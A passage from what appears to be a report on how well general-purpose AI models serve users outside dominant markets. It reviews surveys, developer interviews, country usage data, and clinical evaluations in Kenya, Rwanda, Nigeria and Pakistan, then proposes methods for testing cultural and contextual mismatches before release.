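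The 42% acceptance rate is weak evidence about current models, which are far stronger. The participants came mainly through universities, and most asked direct factual questions. They also avoided political and moral subjects. They were testing a model's knowledge of Denmark rather than asking for help with a problem they needed to solve.

### What users say has gone wrong

Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) reports a survey on people's everyday use of AI. Of 81 respondents in more than 22 countries, 63% said AI had violated their cultural norms at least once. Cohere sells multilingual models, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. It recruited respondents through social media and research communities, which probably attracted people who already cared about the subject. Half of the respondents worked in technology or engineering, and 85% used AI at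 least daily.

"At least once" is also an easy threshold for heavy users to meet. Someone who has three conversations a day has about 1,000 in a year. If one conversation in 1,000 violated a norm, their chance of encountering at least one violation that year would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63%. The survey figure is therefore consistent with violations being rare, or with their being common for some people and absent for others. The survey didn't ask which models people had used.

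Another headline figure is even weaker. Cohere reports that 67% of respondents expressed moderate to strong agreement that AI would marginalise their culture or reduce it to stereotypes. But this counts everyone who chose 3 or more on a five-point scale, which people answering at random would do 60% of the time.

The individual complaints are more useful. A Croatian respondent who asked in the Kajkavian dialect couldn't find out whether the number 11 tram was running, although questions about a Toronto line worked with any of its nicknames. An Egyptian who asked what a wedding costs got estimates unrelated to current prices. A German complained that AI gets formality wrong, so the problem also affects people in the dominant markets. About nine in ten respondents whose main language wasn't English said they sometimes switched language when using AI, mostly to English and mainly because they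 expected better answers.

### What people who build local services find

People who adapt a model for a school or clinic see failures that users may never report. For *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten AI developers and seven subject specialists for 60 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees worked on eight free services in India, Bangladesh, Colombia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Ghana. The smallest service was a veterinary chatbot with fewer than 500 users, and one of the largest was PROMPTS, a text-message health service for about 350,000 women.

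Some failures were familiar, such as a tool for Indian teachers illustrating a nutrition lesson with Caesar salad, which rural children don't eat. The team largely fixed this by asking for Indian examples in the prompt, so the model evidently had the knowledge but wasn't using it. Others came from the language. The veterinary chatbot gave treatments for goats when farmers asked about lambs, because the Tamil word for goat is also part of the word for lamb.

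Local institutions also decided what counted as a good answer. Teachers had to submit lesson plans to their supervisors, so they wouldn't use even a good plan if it was in the wrong format. The required format differed between Telangana and Karnataka. In Andhra Pradesh, the government promotes natural farming, so FarmerChat, an advice service for farmers, uses only the state's own documents there. General advice on pesticides could be agronomically correct but unusable. A test of local customs would miss both problems because lesson formats and farming policies aren't customs.

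Developers told Dennison and colleagues that they started with standard benchmarks but soon found them limited. When the FarmerChat team was choosing speech-recognition software, for example, the usual measure, word error rate, was not enough because it counts all words equally. A system that gets five filler words in 100 wrong scores the same as one that gets five crop names wrong. About a fifth of the vocabulary that farmers used was agricultural, and confusing "masoor" (red lentil) with "mushroom" could ruin a query. The team transcribed recordings of its own users and added a score that penalised errors in agricultural terms. It then tested each new system on those recordings and found large differences between systems.

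*Next-Billion AI Index* (Rawat, He and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, cites these interviews as finding that dominant benchmarks were insufficient for local contexts. This is a fair summary of the practitioners' experience, but the interviews didn't measure how well benchmarks predict local performance. The best-documented example concerns speech recognition, and most of the other teams judged language quality informally. Nobody checked whether a standard benchmark would have led the teams to choose the same model. Rawat and colleagues also held eleven interviews with people building AI for emerging markets, who stressed cost, usability, reliability and trust, but they were commenting on a proposed index that already included such factors.

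The first set of interviews has other limitations. Two of the four researchers had helped build three of the eight services, although they took no part in the interviews. The study covered only services that had reached real users, and it didn't interview those users. The teams checked accuracy and obvious dangers but had no time or money to look for subtler harms, such as caste bias. The small number of complaints about the models' values is therefore weak evidence that those values were acceptable.

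The PROMPTS service suggests that local needs don't always require local models. Its developers trained their own Swahili model because commercial ones weren't good enough, but commercial models later overtook it. One developer still defended the decision, because waiting a year would have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers.

### What people ask for in different countries

Some AI companies now publish summaries of their usage records by country. These records are far larger than a set of 17 interviews, which can't show what millions of users want. Anthropic (2026) had Claude classify a million conversations from one week in November 2025 and found that 46% were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal matters. Coursework made up a larger share in poorer countries, and personal use a larger share in richer ones. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gives the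 company's first country-by-country figures for ChatGPT. Making, finding or analysing images and other media accounted for 7.8% of messages worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

Software accounted for 45.2% of the tasks that Indians brought to Claude, according to Anthropic's brief on India. This was the highest share of any country, followed by Vietnam (42.1%) and Egypt (39.2%). OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Indians asked about coding at nearly three times the rate of the median country, and about education at nearly twice the rate.

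India ranked second in total use of Claude but 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, and four states with large technology industries accounted for more than half of the country's use. The usage figures therefore cover a small and unusual part of the population, and they don't show that India needs help with software above all.

### Why usage records miss needs

This selection can make a chatbot's logs very unrepresentative of a country's adults. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 adults are programmers, and that half of them use the chatbot and send 20 requests a week, which makes 2,000 requests. Of the other 9,800 adults, 1% use it and send two requests a week, which makes 196. Programmers, who are 2% of adults, would then send 91% of the requests. A developer who built a test for that country from the chatbot's logs would write mostly programming questions.

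Different products also attract different people. In November 2025, 51% of Indian conversations with Claude were about work, compared with around 35% of Indian messages to ChatGPT. The two companies count different units and use different categories, which may explain some of the gap. But a country's needs appear different depending on which company's data one uses.

Widening access should reduce the problem, though it's unclear how fast. OpenAI found that parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania were catching up in messages per person by mid-2026, but Anthropic found no sign in late 2025 that countries with low use of Claude were catching up.

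Even data from every user would have gaps, because people ask for what they expect a tool to handle. The Croatian who gets no answer about the tram will probably stop asking, and it will then look from the logs as if few Croatians care about trams. Cohere warns that this can become a cycle, since people who get poor answers use the tool less and so supply less of the data that could improve it. The nurse's message would appear in the logs as a medical question, with no sign of the missing malaria drug.

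Companies remove more information when they process the records. To protect privacy, Anthropic drops any country-task combination with fewer than 15 conversations. Most of its comparisons between countries require at least 200 conversations per country, and in a country at that minimum, a task would have to make up 7.5% of use to appear. The tasks come from O*NET, a US government database of what American workers do, so the work of a street trader in Lagos has to be classified under the nearest American description. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and countries without enough data.

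Logs are also poor evidence of whether an answer worked. Anthropic estimates task success by having Claude assess the conversations. If Claude answers without checking whether a drug is in stock, it may well miss that omission when it grades the reply.

Asking people about their hopes avoids some of these limits. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer held open-ended conversations with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. One Nigerian entrepreneur had no savings and hoped AI might help change that, which a count of requests would hardly reveal. But everyone interviewed already used Claude and had agreed to be interviewed by an AI. Outside researchers can't easily correct for this, because a few companies hold most of the data. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish often answer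 the companies' own questions. Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of its usage data, which broadens the range of questions, but the data still covers only Claude users.

Records from local services cover some people whom chatbot logs miss. PROMPTS receives nearly 12,000 questions a day by text message, many from women who have only a basic phone and can't afford mobile data, but its records contain only what the women thought to ask. To learn about needs that nobody types into a phone, researchers have to start with people's work and daily problems, for instance by spending a week in the nurse's clinic.

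## Evaluations of medical advice in Africa and South Asia

Medical researchers have built several tests from the problems clinic staff face every day. They have collected questions from nurses, reviewed the advice a model gave during real consultations and, in a few cases, checked on the patients afterwards. Much of this evidence counts against the idea that general-purpose models systematically miss what people outside the dominant markets need. Its strength depends on what the researchers told the models and what the people judging the advice could see.

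### Questions from nurses and community health workers

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) draws on 7,606 short scenarios that 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties wrote about the kinds of patients they see. The researchers sampled 507 of these, on subjects from newborn care to gender-based violence. Five models from 2025 answered them: GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the medical model MedGemma from Google, and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A group of 51 Kenyan doctors answered the same scenarios. Six family physicians with at least ten years' experience in Kenya then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, without knowing who had written them. The table gives four of the criteria.

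| What the physicians scored | Kenyan doctors | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.72 |
| Leaves out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.68 |
| Addresses the question asked | 2.99 | 4.74 |
| Takes account of local culture and resources | 4.33 | 4.86 |

Of these four scores, o3's highest was for local fit, the criterion on which a model that treated Kenya as if it were the United States should do worst. The doctors trailed o3 by about two points on the other criteria but by only half a point on local fit, which reflects their local knowledge.

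The models had help that the doctors lacked. The prompt told each model to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and give guidance that suited a community nurse there and drew on local guidelines. It therefore named the country and asked for one of the qualities that the physicians would score. The doctors didn't know the scoring criteria. They wrote by hand, typically about 100 words, while the models' typical answers ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,015 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A doctor who assumes that a nurse will take a child's temperature may not write it down, and can lose marks as a result. More than half of the doctors also had less than a year's experience. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks weren't equivalent, and that some of the doctors may have scored low because they sensibly allowed for drug supplies and patients' costs.

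These objections weaken the comparison with doctors more than they weaken the 4.86 itself. Experienced Kenyan physicians read o3's answers and found little that didn't suit Kenya. But both groups scored near the top on local fit, so the criterion may have been too lenient to distinguish very good local advice from passable advice. Pairs of physicians also agreed only slightly to moderately on individual answers, so small differences between models aren't meaningful.

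In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) found much the same in Rwanda. They asked 101 community health workers, who provide basic care after brief training, to record questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Senior Rwandan doctors rated answers to 506 of these questions on similar criteria. The best model in English, Google's Gemini 2 Flash, averaged 4.56. It beat local general practitioners by 0.83 points on average, and by at least 0.38 on every criterion, including understanding of the local context. These practitioners had two to five years' experience, and the senior nurses who also took part had at least five, so the Kenyan doctors' inexperience can't fully explain why models did better.

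Gemini's lead was smaller on some subjects. It scored lowest, at 4.32, on water, sanitation and hygiene, which was the general practitioners' best subject, at 3.99. Local people may have an advantage there, because advice on clean water probably depends more than most on what a village has. The pattern could also be chance, because dividing 506 questions among 18 subjects leaves few in each.

Four of the five models did almost as well in Kinyarwanda as in English, scoring an average of 0.15 points lower. However, linguists had first corrected the transcripts, which made the task easier than it would be in a village. The fifth model, a medical model called Meditron-70B, produced unusable answers in Kinyarwanda and had the lowest score in English.

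Both studies filtered out incomplete questions. The Rwandan trainers told health workers to include everything an expert would need, and nurses then rejected 1,534 of 7,143 recordings, some because they lacked essential information. In Kenya, doctors discarded incomplete scenarios before answering the rest. Both studies would probably have rejected a message as short as the nurse's about the child with a fever. The filtering gives doctors and models a fair chance to answer, but it removes the cases in which a model would have to notice that something was missing, which makes it nearly the opposite of an embedded test. The physicians could also judge only whether a drug is normally available in Kenya or Rwanda, not whether a particular clinic had it in stock.

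### Advice during real consultations

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe on their own, see most patients. In 2024 Penda added a button to its electronic records that sent a patient's notes to GPT-4o and returned comments on the diagnosis and treatment. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024.

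They judged that 99% of the model's answers fully or mostly followed local guidelines, although nobody had trained the model on Kenyan records or given it the guidelines. Only seven answers fit poorly with the patient's culture, means or available resources. But in 1,153 of the records, the notes described no constraint that called for adaptation. The seven problems therefore come from the other 316 records, a rate of 2.2% instead of the 0.5% across all records.

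The rate also depends on the question. The physicians judged whether the model's diagnostic reasoning suited the patient's clinical and social context, including the diseases common in the area. They found a partial mismatch in 78 records and a complete one in seven, which together make up 5.8% of the total. These 85 records are still a small minority, but they are about twelve times the seven that a reader might take away from the study.

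Ordinary medical mistakes were more common than cultural ones. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 answers (7.8%) and considered 37 of them a major concern. The most common faults were recommending an unsuitable drug (54 answers) and failing to consider an important diagnosis (37). The physicians labelled only three of the 115 answers as culturally or contextually inappropriate.

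Agweyu and colleagues write that inappropriate advice was often poorly tailored to Kenya, for instance because it called for tests the clinics didn't have or drugs that weren't on local lists, but three cases out of 115 don't support "often". The physicians may have recorded some of these cases under another heading, since a drug that a clinic can't supply is also an unsuitable drug. If so, the published count understates the problem, and readers can't tell from the paper by how much.

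Some individual errors are easier to interpret. The model flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level and readings fall with altitude. GPT-4o could probably have explained the effect of altitude if asked, so it seems to have had the relevant knowledge but not used it. In another case, the model read a clinician's "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. International health organisations use the same letters for female genital cutting, so the model may have relied on what outsiders write about Africa instead of what Kenyan clinicians write in their notes. This second error doesn't come from treating a Kenyan patient as an American.

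Clinicians followed 58% of the harmful recommendations, at least in part, but only 22% of the beneficial ones. A later audit of the major concerns found that in many of these cases the model had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who kept to the original plan would then count as having followed harmful advice, while one who ignored a useful correction would count as having rejected good advice. Both figures therefore partly measure how reluctant people are to change a plan, and may not mean that clinicians were worse than chance at telling good advice from bad.

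Suggestions that don't fit local conditions can do harm even when they are rare, because clinicians who have seen a few may stop reading the good ones. In a separate study, Penda's clinicians said they lost confidence in the tool when it suggested a drug that was unavailable or outside the local protocol.

### Better notes and better care

Penda rebuilt the tool in early 2025 so that it ran in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The new prompt summarised Kenyan guidelines and described Penda's clinics, but in the first weeks clinicians reported that the tool called for tests they couldn't do and patient history they didn't routinely collect. Staff then changed the prompt. People who knew the clinics could therefore reduce the problem without training a new model.

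*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the new AI tool across 39,849 patient visits. Penda had assigned the tool at random within each clinic. Physicians who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The published figures imply that about 49% of visits with the tool still had a treatment error, compared with about 57% without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and the calls reached fewer than 40% of patients.

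OpenAI, which makes the model, funded and co-wrote the study. Of the 108 physicians who rated the notes, only 29 were from Kenya, though all 108 knew that the visits took place there and which resources were available. The benefit also depended on more than the model. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could be due to chance. The larger improvement came after Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left serious warnings unresolved.

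A randomised trial at Penda's clinics followed in mid-2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report on 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failures included patients returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers found a lower failure rate with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Physicians also reviewed 2,000 of the clinicians' notes, and the odds that they rated the diagnosis and treatment plan more highly were about 1.7 times as great with the tool.

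In all of these Penda studies, the people who judged the advice favourably had read notes but had not met the patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that matters. At two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a model's comments. A physician independently examined the same patients and treated them, then judged the health worker's original and revised plans, which were unlabelled.

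The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of cases that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and that share fell by only 0.9 percentage points after the model's comments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the margin of error, a true fall of more than about four points is unlikely.

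Academic physicians in Kano also read the notes for 59 of the patients. Their ratings showed that the model's comments cut the share of plans with an error by 16 points. The treating physicians' ratings for the same patients showed a fall of 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Both groups practised in the same city, so local knowledge in general can't explain the difference, though chance could explain some of it with 59 patients.

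Much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic physicians expected this to do more good than the treating physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or that the treating physicians may have learned from talking to the patients that intensive treatment was unlikely to last. If the second explanation is right, the model's advice suited the disease but not the patients' circumstances, and no one could have known this from the notes alone.

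This is a reason to discount the high scores for local fit in Kenya and Rwanda, where the raters also worked only from text. But the Kano study measured how a model's comments changed a health worker's plan, and health workers adopted only about a third of the recommendations. Good advice would produce the same result if health workers didn't follow it. Missing information was not the main problem either, because giving the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded improved its advice only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

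Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, describe a plan to transcribe recordings of consultations between community health workers and patients in two Rwandan districts. The recordings should capture some details that tidy notes leave out.

Laboratory results from Kano also complicate the example of the nurse and the child with a fever, in which failing to mention malaria is a sign of cultural blindness. Health workers in Kano ordered a malaria test for 54% of patients, but only 2.6% turned out to have malaria. The model's comments reduced testing to 50%, still well above the physicians' 24%. The comments also raised testing for urinary infections from 8% to 12% of patients and for anaemia from 9% to 15%, without a significant increase in the cases found. The researchers had written the prompt to discourage excessive testing,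 so the extra tests may reflect habits the model learned from better-equipped health systems, though this can't be confirmed from the study.

### Low scores in Nigeria and Pakistan

Two other studies report much weaker results. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 fictional patients with fever, which a program generated using statistics from 1,200 real ones at public health centres in south-western Nigeria. Models had to choose between emergency referral, same-day referral and treatment at the centre. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in 67.5% of cases, and three versions of Meta's Llama did so in 59.5%, 43.0% and 39.0%.

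Emergency referral was the right answer in half of the cases, so a program that always chose it would score 50% and beat two of the Llama models. It would also score perfectly on the paper's safety measure, which counts every answer to an emergency except "treat here" as safe. All six models had perfect safety scores, including one that classified only one of 200 patients correctly. That model and another mostly failed to answer in the required format. The researchers had limited replies to 150 tokens (about 100 words), which may have cut them off before they reached a decision.

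The researcher who set all the correct answers also founded a medical service that runs on Claude Sonnet, the model that ranked first. The paper gives both 40 and 47 as the number of patients who should have stayed at the centre. More importantly, the study has no matching set of patients from another country. A model that misjudges fevers in Nigerian patients may misjudge them just as often in American patients, so a low score is evidence of poor triage, not of cultural blindness. The prompt also named the Nigerian treatment guidelines, so the models did not have to guess the country.

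In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could pick out medical problems, tests and treatments in notes from a Pakistani cancer hospital and in a public collection of American notes. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of phrases the model marked that were correct with the share of all correct phrases that it found. GatorTron, one of four small medical models in the study, had the largest drop in score between the two sets of notes.

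| Model | American notes | Pakistani notes |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTron after training on American notes | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GatorTron after training on Pakistani notes | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) without extra training | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The paper concludes that publicly available models, which learn mostly from rich countries' data, are unreliable in Pakistan. That holds for the small models, which have at most 354 million parameters. But the drop is at least as large when models trained on Pakistani notes are tested on American ones, so it seems to come from narrow training on one kind of note more than from anything particular to American data. ChatGPT, the only general-purpose model in the study, did better on the Pakistani notes, but this doesn't prove that it understood Pakistan better than the United States, because the Pakistani notes may have been easier. Finding a drug's name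 in a note is also a very different task from advising someone which drug to take.

Neither study is good evidence that general-purpose models give worse advice in Nigeria or Pakistan than elsewhere. The results from Kenya and Rwanda are more relevant, so it matters why they were so favourable.

### Why the models did well

Stating the country probably helped, because models often contain more information about a society than they use, and the prompt made it clear that the nurse worked in Kenya. Mwaniki and colleagues used the same prompt throughout, so their results can't show how much difference it made. Running the 507 scenarios again without the mention of Kenya would be a simple way to find out. Some of the benefit might remain, since a nurse's wording or a reference to a local programme can reveal the country.

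English is another likely reason. Kenyan nurses train, keep records and receive national guidelines in English, so a model trained mostly on English text faced no language barrier. The Rwandan results suggest that a language barrier matters less than feared for strong models, at least when someone has cleaned up the question.

Medicine also has unusually good written sources. Health ministries publish treatment guidelines, and many of their recommendations follow the World Health Organization's, so a model that knows the international guidelines can agree with Kenyan ones most of the time. The 99% agreement at Penda's clinics would be better evidence of local knowledge if the physicians had separately counted the cases in which Kenyan guidance differs from American or British guidance. No equivalent document covers how to raise a difficult diagnosis with a grandmother, or what a clinic does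 when a delivery is late. Good results in medicine are therefore a poor guide to how models will do on subjects that people seldom write down.

The last possible explanation is that the models were compared with a weak human baseline. This explains some of their lead in Kenya, but it can't explain why local physicians rated the models' answers so highly in absolute terms.

### Comparison with the help available

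Mwaniki and colleagues chose very junior doctors for the Kenyan comparison because doctors like these usually supervise nurses in Kenya's public clinics. This makes the comparison relevant to a nurse deciding whether to consult a model. She needs to know how its advice compares with the advice she could otherwise get, and she may not be able to consult a specialist in Nairobi. The model is also available at night and costs about a cent per answer.

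A model can give better advice than local doctors and still be culturally blind. Suppose a doctor would give adequate advice on 60 of a nurse's next 100 questions and a model on 80, and that ignorance of local conditions causes 2 of the doctor's 40 failures and 10 of the model's 20. The nurse would be right to use the model, even though it would make five times as many errors from ignorance of local conditions. Finding out whether a model serves Kenya as well as the United States requires comparing its advice in the two countries, which a comparison with Kenyan doctors doesn't do.

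Mwaniki and colleagues allowed the doctors, like the models, only one written reply. A doctor on the telephone can ask what the clinic has in stock before recommending anything, and a model could do so too, but the study's scores don't show whether the doctors or the models would have asked.

Nurses and health workers can sometimes use both a model and human experts. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India that keeps human experts involved in answering. A local expert may know which medicines arrived this month, information that a model can't get from guidelines.

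## How to test for mismatches before release

Developers need several kinds of test to find these mismatches before release, because each kind misses something. Direct questions can show that a model knows about a custom without showing whether it uses that knowledge when nobody asks about it. Usage records leave out problems that people never type in. If testers write the questions before consulting local people, the testers' own assumptions will determine what counts as a problem.

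Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, argue for "intentionally cultural evaluation", in which testers examine the cultural assumptions behind every choice they make, including the tasks, the scoring and the language. This applies to tests that look neutral as well as to openly cultural ones. In Korea, for example, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather, so a writing test that rewards getting straight to the point could mark down a good Korean email. The work is a position paper without experiments, so it doesn't show that such testing finds more faults. But a developer could still follow most of its advice in stages, for example when testing an advice tool for rural clinics in northern Nigeria.

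### Finding the problems

Testers should start by asking local people which problems matter. Someone who has never worked in a clinic that runs out of malaria drugs is unlikely to write a test about such a shortage. Oh and colleagues call such gaps "unknown unknowns" and recommend that communities help design the tasks.

A health test translated from English may leave out what Indian users want to know about the symptoms and care of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) give this example in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*. They point to Samiksha, an evaluation that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built with Indian community health workers, who contributed the terms people use for health problems and preferences about answer length.

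Chatbot logs are a poor substitute for these conversations. In WildChat, a public collection that researchers often use, more than half of the queries are in English and over 40% of the IP addresses are in Western countries, according to Oh and colleagues.

Whom the testers ask also matters. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's report for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, recommends that developing countries begin with a national assessment of AI risks. The assessment would draw on affected communities, engineers and local experts in fields such as sociology, history and journalism. A developer can consult a similar mix of people without waiting for governments to finish their assessments. For the clinic tool, that means nurses, patients, relatives and whoever orders the drugs. A panel of senior doctors would probably say more about guidelines than about drug shortages.

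People don't always remember routine problems in an interview. Staff at 20 clinics could instead spend two weeks noting each time they had to change a standard plan for a local reason. The testers would draw tasks from these notes, favoring common and dangerous problems, and finalize the list before running any model. If they choose problems after seeing which ones a model fails, as OpenAI did for IndQA, the score no longer measures how well the model would do in ordinary use.

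### Writing the tasks

Local people should write the tasks as they would type them to a chatbot, with half-sentences, abbreviations and mixed languages where those are normal. Translated tasks tend to lose these features.

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) is a partial test for cultural mismatches. It has 6,448 prompts for Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Each prompt pairs a short text with a picture, for example "Should I gift this?" with a photograph of a clock. A clock is a taboo gift in Chinese culture because the phrase for giving one sounds like a phrase for attending a funeral.

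Local teams chose the problems, but they wrote the prompts in English first, mostly from fixed templates, and native speakers translated them. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that the templates underrepresent natural phrasing. The Korean team also rewrote 150 prompts with local vocabulary and realistic situations to bring out the problem more naturally, which suggests that direct translation hadn't fully captured it.

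Perhaps a quarter of the tasks should contain no local problem. Otherwise a model could do well by adding a warning about local customs to every answer. The embedded requests in XL-SafetyBench could not penalise this. A few tasks should also break the usual pattern, for instance by coming from a well-stocked private clinic in the same district.

### Three versions of each task

Testers then prepare each task in three versions. For the nurse's empty shelf, they might look like this.

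| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct question | Which malaria treatments does Nigeria's guideline allow for a three-year-old when the first-choice drug is unavailable? |
| Stated context | I'm a nurse at a rural clinic in northern Nigeria. We have no doctor, and our usual malaria drug has run out. A three-year-old has had a fever for two days. What should I do? |
| Natural cues | Child, three, fever two days. Malaria shelf is bare till the Kano truck comes Thursday. What should I do? |

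The natural cues have to be enough to identify the problem. The nurse's original message contained no hint of where she was, so the best reply would have been a question. Testers can show the version with natural cues to a few nurses who haven't seen the other versions. If most of them can't tell what the problem is, the testers should add a cue or keep the task only to test for clarifying questions.

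*Pluralis* shows what happens without this check. One of its English examples, filed under Taiwan, pairs a picture of a pit bull with the question "should I keep this as a pet?" The answer key marks an encouraging reply as the most serious kind of violation, apparently because Taiwan restricts the breed, but nothing in the prompt points to Taiwan. A model could avoid the error only by saying that the rules on pit bulls differ between countries, though that would be good advice.

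When a model asks a sensible question, the tester should answer it from a prepared fact sheet and score the model's next reply. Each version needs a fresh conversation so that context from the previous one doesn't carry over. The tester should also run each version several times. When Parrish and colleagues collected three answers to the same prompt from the same model, raters gave all three the same verdict on cultural appropriateness for only 72% to 83% of prompts.

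Suppose a model gets the following scores on tasks that contain a local problem and on a matching set of American tasks. Points lost are the drop from a perfect 100 for direct questions, and the drop from the score in the row above for later rows.

| Version | Nigeria: score | Nigeria: points lost | United States: score | United States: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 80 | 20 | 90 | 10 |
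| Stated context | 70 | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| Natural cues | 45 | 25 | 80 | 5 |

The model falls 55 points short in Nigeria on the version closest to real use. Missing knowledge accounts for 20 of these points, failure to apply knowledge when the context is plain accounts for 10, and failure to infer the context accounts for 25. Local documents or a search tool could supply the missing knowledge, and training on realistic cases could help the model apply what it knows. To address the failure to infer context, the developer could train the model to ask about the user's situation or have the app tell it where the user is. If the finished product will pass on the user's location automatically, the testers should include it in every version.

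The American scores are necessary because a model may be bad at inferring unstated context everywhere. Here the model loses 25 points at that stage in Nigeria and 5 in the United States, so about 20 points of the loss seem to be specific to Nigeria. Comparing losses is safer than comparing raw scores because the Nigerian tasks may be harder, and each loss compares versions of the same tasks. The comparison can still mislead if the writers in one country chose subtler cues.

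The split is also only approximate, because the model passes some tasks only when the context is stated. Out of 100 tasks, it might pass 65 in both versions, 15 only as direct questions and 5 only with stated context. The scores are then 80 for direct questions and 70 with stated context, a difference of 10, although the model failed to apply its knowledge on 15 tasks. Testers should therefore publish the number of tasks in each group along with the totals. Repeating part of the test in another language that local users know would help to separate weak language skills from missing knowledge.

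### How many tasks to write

The margin of error on a score at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of independent tasks. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. At a score of 50%, for example, the margin is 9.8 points either way with 100 tasks and 4.9 points with 400.

Tasks built on the same norm are not independent, because a model that doesn't know the norm tends to fail all of them. Suppose testers write 100 tasks from 20 norms, five for each, as in XL-SafetyBench. The effective number of tasks is n/(1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of tasks, m is the number per norm, and r measures how alike the results within a norm are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.5, the 100 tasks count as about 33 independent ones and the margin of error is 17 points. If r is 1, they count as 20 and the margin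 is 22 points. Money is then better spent on finding more norms than on writing more tasks about the same ones.

The losses between versions also have margins of error. In the example, results got worse on 15 tasks and better on 5, a net loss of 10 points. With 100 independent tasks, the margin on that loss is about 8.5 points, so the true loss could be from about 2 to 18 points. With 400 tasks and the same proportions, the margin falls to 4.3 points. A hundred tasks are enough to detect the 25-point failure to infer context, but barely enough to show that the 10-point loss is real.

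### Scoring by local judges

Several local people should score each answer, because one person's score can't show whether others would agree. Parrish and colleagues used three per answer and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In South Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. This difference is hard to interpret because hired raters judged the English answers and members of the research team judged the Korean ones.

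A poorly chosen panel can still show high agreement. Three volunteers rated all the Bangladeshi answers, and nobody recorded their backgrounds. In India, all the Hindi and Tamil raters were Hindu, which matters when they judge whether an answer offends a religious community. The Singapore panel had Malay and Tamil groups but no Chinese one, although the clock prompt comes from the Singapore set. These gaps are documented, but *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports that most safety datasets contain no information about their raters' cultural or geographical background.

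Testers should report how much the judges disagree as well as their average approval rate. Suppose five judges each review the same 100 answers from a model, and the average approval rate is 60%. All five may have approved the same 60 answers and rejected the other 40, which the developer can then repair. Or three judges may have approved every answer and two none, which means the community is split. In that case there may be no rewrite that satisfies everyone, and the model may do better to set out the options.

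Rating scales are also a problem because people in different countries use them differently. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. An average of 3.4 in Japan and 4.1 in the United States could therefore describe equally good answers. Concrete yes-or-no questions, such as "Could the nurse follow this advice with what the clinic has?", reduce the problem. Judges need the clinic's stock list to answer that question.

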